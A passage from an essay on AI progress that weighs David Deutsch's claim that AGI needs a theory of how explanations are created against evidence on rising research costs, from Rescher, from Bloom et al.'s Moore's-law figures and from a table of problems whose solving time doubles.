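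A universal computer can simulate any physical object, which Deutsch says he proved in the 1980s from the quantum theory of computation. A brain is a physical object, so some program must be able to do what a brain does.

Deutsch attributes the lack of progress to programmers' inability to specify what they want. Someone who needs a program to convert temperatures can say exactly which outputs are correct. But if the program's job is to propose new explanations of dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together, a list of acceptable explanations can't serve as the specification, because whoever wrote it would already have created them. Deutsch concludes that programmers first need a philosophical theory of how people create explanations, and that faster computers won't supply one. In his account, this missing theory is the bottleneck, and perhaps only a single idea is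 needed to remove it, though it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had.

Readers discussed the essay in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. One objected that a program could generate hypotheses at random and check them against the data, so nobody would need to list the right answers in advance. On this view, creativity is just search. Another reader replied that this is no more helpful than saying dark matter is just physics, because the difficulty is picking out reasonable hypotheses quickly.

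Both of them were partly right. R1-Zero learned reasoning by trial and error because a computer could check its answers. The agents in Kirgis's experiment had no such way to check whether a paper was good, and they did badly.

Deutsch probably still wouldn't admit that there has been progress towards AGI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the points that progress in AI is not progress in AGI and that AI is in one sense the opposite of AGI. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he judges a program by who created the knowledge in its output. If the designer did, the program isn't intelligent, however well it performs. This standard is hard to apply to R1-Zero, because nobody wrote its solutions but its base model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Deutsch's claim of "no progress whatever"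 is difficult to refute, mainly because he does not accept good performance as evidence.

By his own account, his reply to Chomsky and McGinn applies to the people who build today's AI systems but not to the systems themselves. The computers are universal, but he does not think the programs running on them are universal explainers. If anyone wrote a program that was a universal explainer, he would count it as a person, and the reply would apply to it too.

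Language models could have a limit that no amount of data or computing power will remove, and Deutsch's argument could still be right, because researchers could build something else, as engineers did when Edison's direct current could not reach distant customers. The claim that problems in general can be solved therefore doesn't support a forecast that the current approach to AI will overcome all its weaknesses. That forecast needs evidence about the approach itself.

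### Rising costs

A solvable problem may still cost more to solve than anyone will pay. Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that discoveries in natural science require ever more powerful technology. Scientists find most of what their present instruments can reveal, and then have to look at higher energies, lower temperatures or greater distances. J. J. Thomson discovered the electron in 1897 with a glass tube that fitted on a bench. The physicists who found the Higgs boson in 2012 needed a ring-shaped tunnel 27 kilometres long.

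Rescher suggested that the number of first-rate discoveries grows only with the logarithm of total effort. If the first 10 units of effort yield one such discovery, the second requires a total of 100 units and the third 1,000. He expected science to slow down, but not end, once society stopped increasing the resources it spends on research.

The argument is strongest where knowledge depends on reaching new physical conditions, but some important discoveries in AI needed no new hardware. Anyone who thought of residual connections could have tried them on the computers already in use.

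Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the rise in effort. They treat growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. Bloom and his co-authors report declines everywhere they looked, and Clancy's review of this and related work, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, also finds research effort rising across varied fields.

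The main criticism concerns the unit of progress. As the blog Nintil explains, the method calculates how much research it takes to sustain the same yearly percentage rate of progress. But doubling from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 adds 2,000, while doubling from 2 billion to 4 billion adds 2 billion, a million times as many. If the second doubling takes 18 times as many researchers, each of them still adds over 55,000 times as many transistors, so research productivity measured in transistors has risen sharply.

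Both units are valid. Percentages are useful for explaining steady growth in living standards and for asking whether exponential growth can continue. But they don't show that an idea of a given size has become harder to find, because the size of the idea depends on the unit. Figures for whole economies are also hard to interpret because they usually rely on total factor productivity, the part of output that economists can't attribute to labour or capital, and this can change for many reasons besides new ideas.

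AI has the same pattern and the same ambiguity. Each year, Epoch's index has risen by about the same number of points, while the computing power used for training has grown several-fold. That looks like Rescher's logarithm, in which each equal step multiplies the effort required. But nobody knows whether a point at the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

Suppose that one research group meets an endless series of problems and can solve all of them, but each takes twice as long as the last:

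| Problem | Years to solve it | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 32 | 63 |
| 7 | 64 | 127 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1,048,575 |

The group solves six problems in the first 63 years and only one in the next 64. Every problem in the series can be solved, and work never stops for good, but the pace falls towards zero.

The group could keep up its original pace by doubling its staff for every new problem, if the work divides perfectly among them. The chip industry has done something like this for half a century. If the staff grew by only half each time, the tenth problem would take about 13 years. AI systems might supply the extra researchers for their own field. The pace would then depend on the returns to research effort, which nobody has measured well. Even without adding staff, the group would produce the same value per year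 throughout if each solution were worth twice as much as the one before, although a single problem could take centuries.
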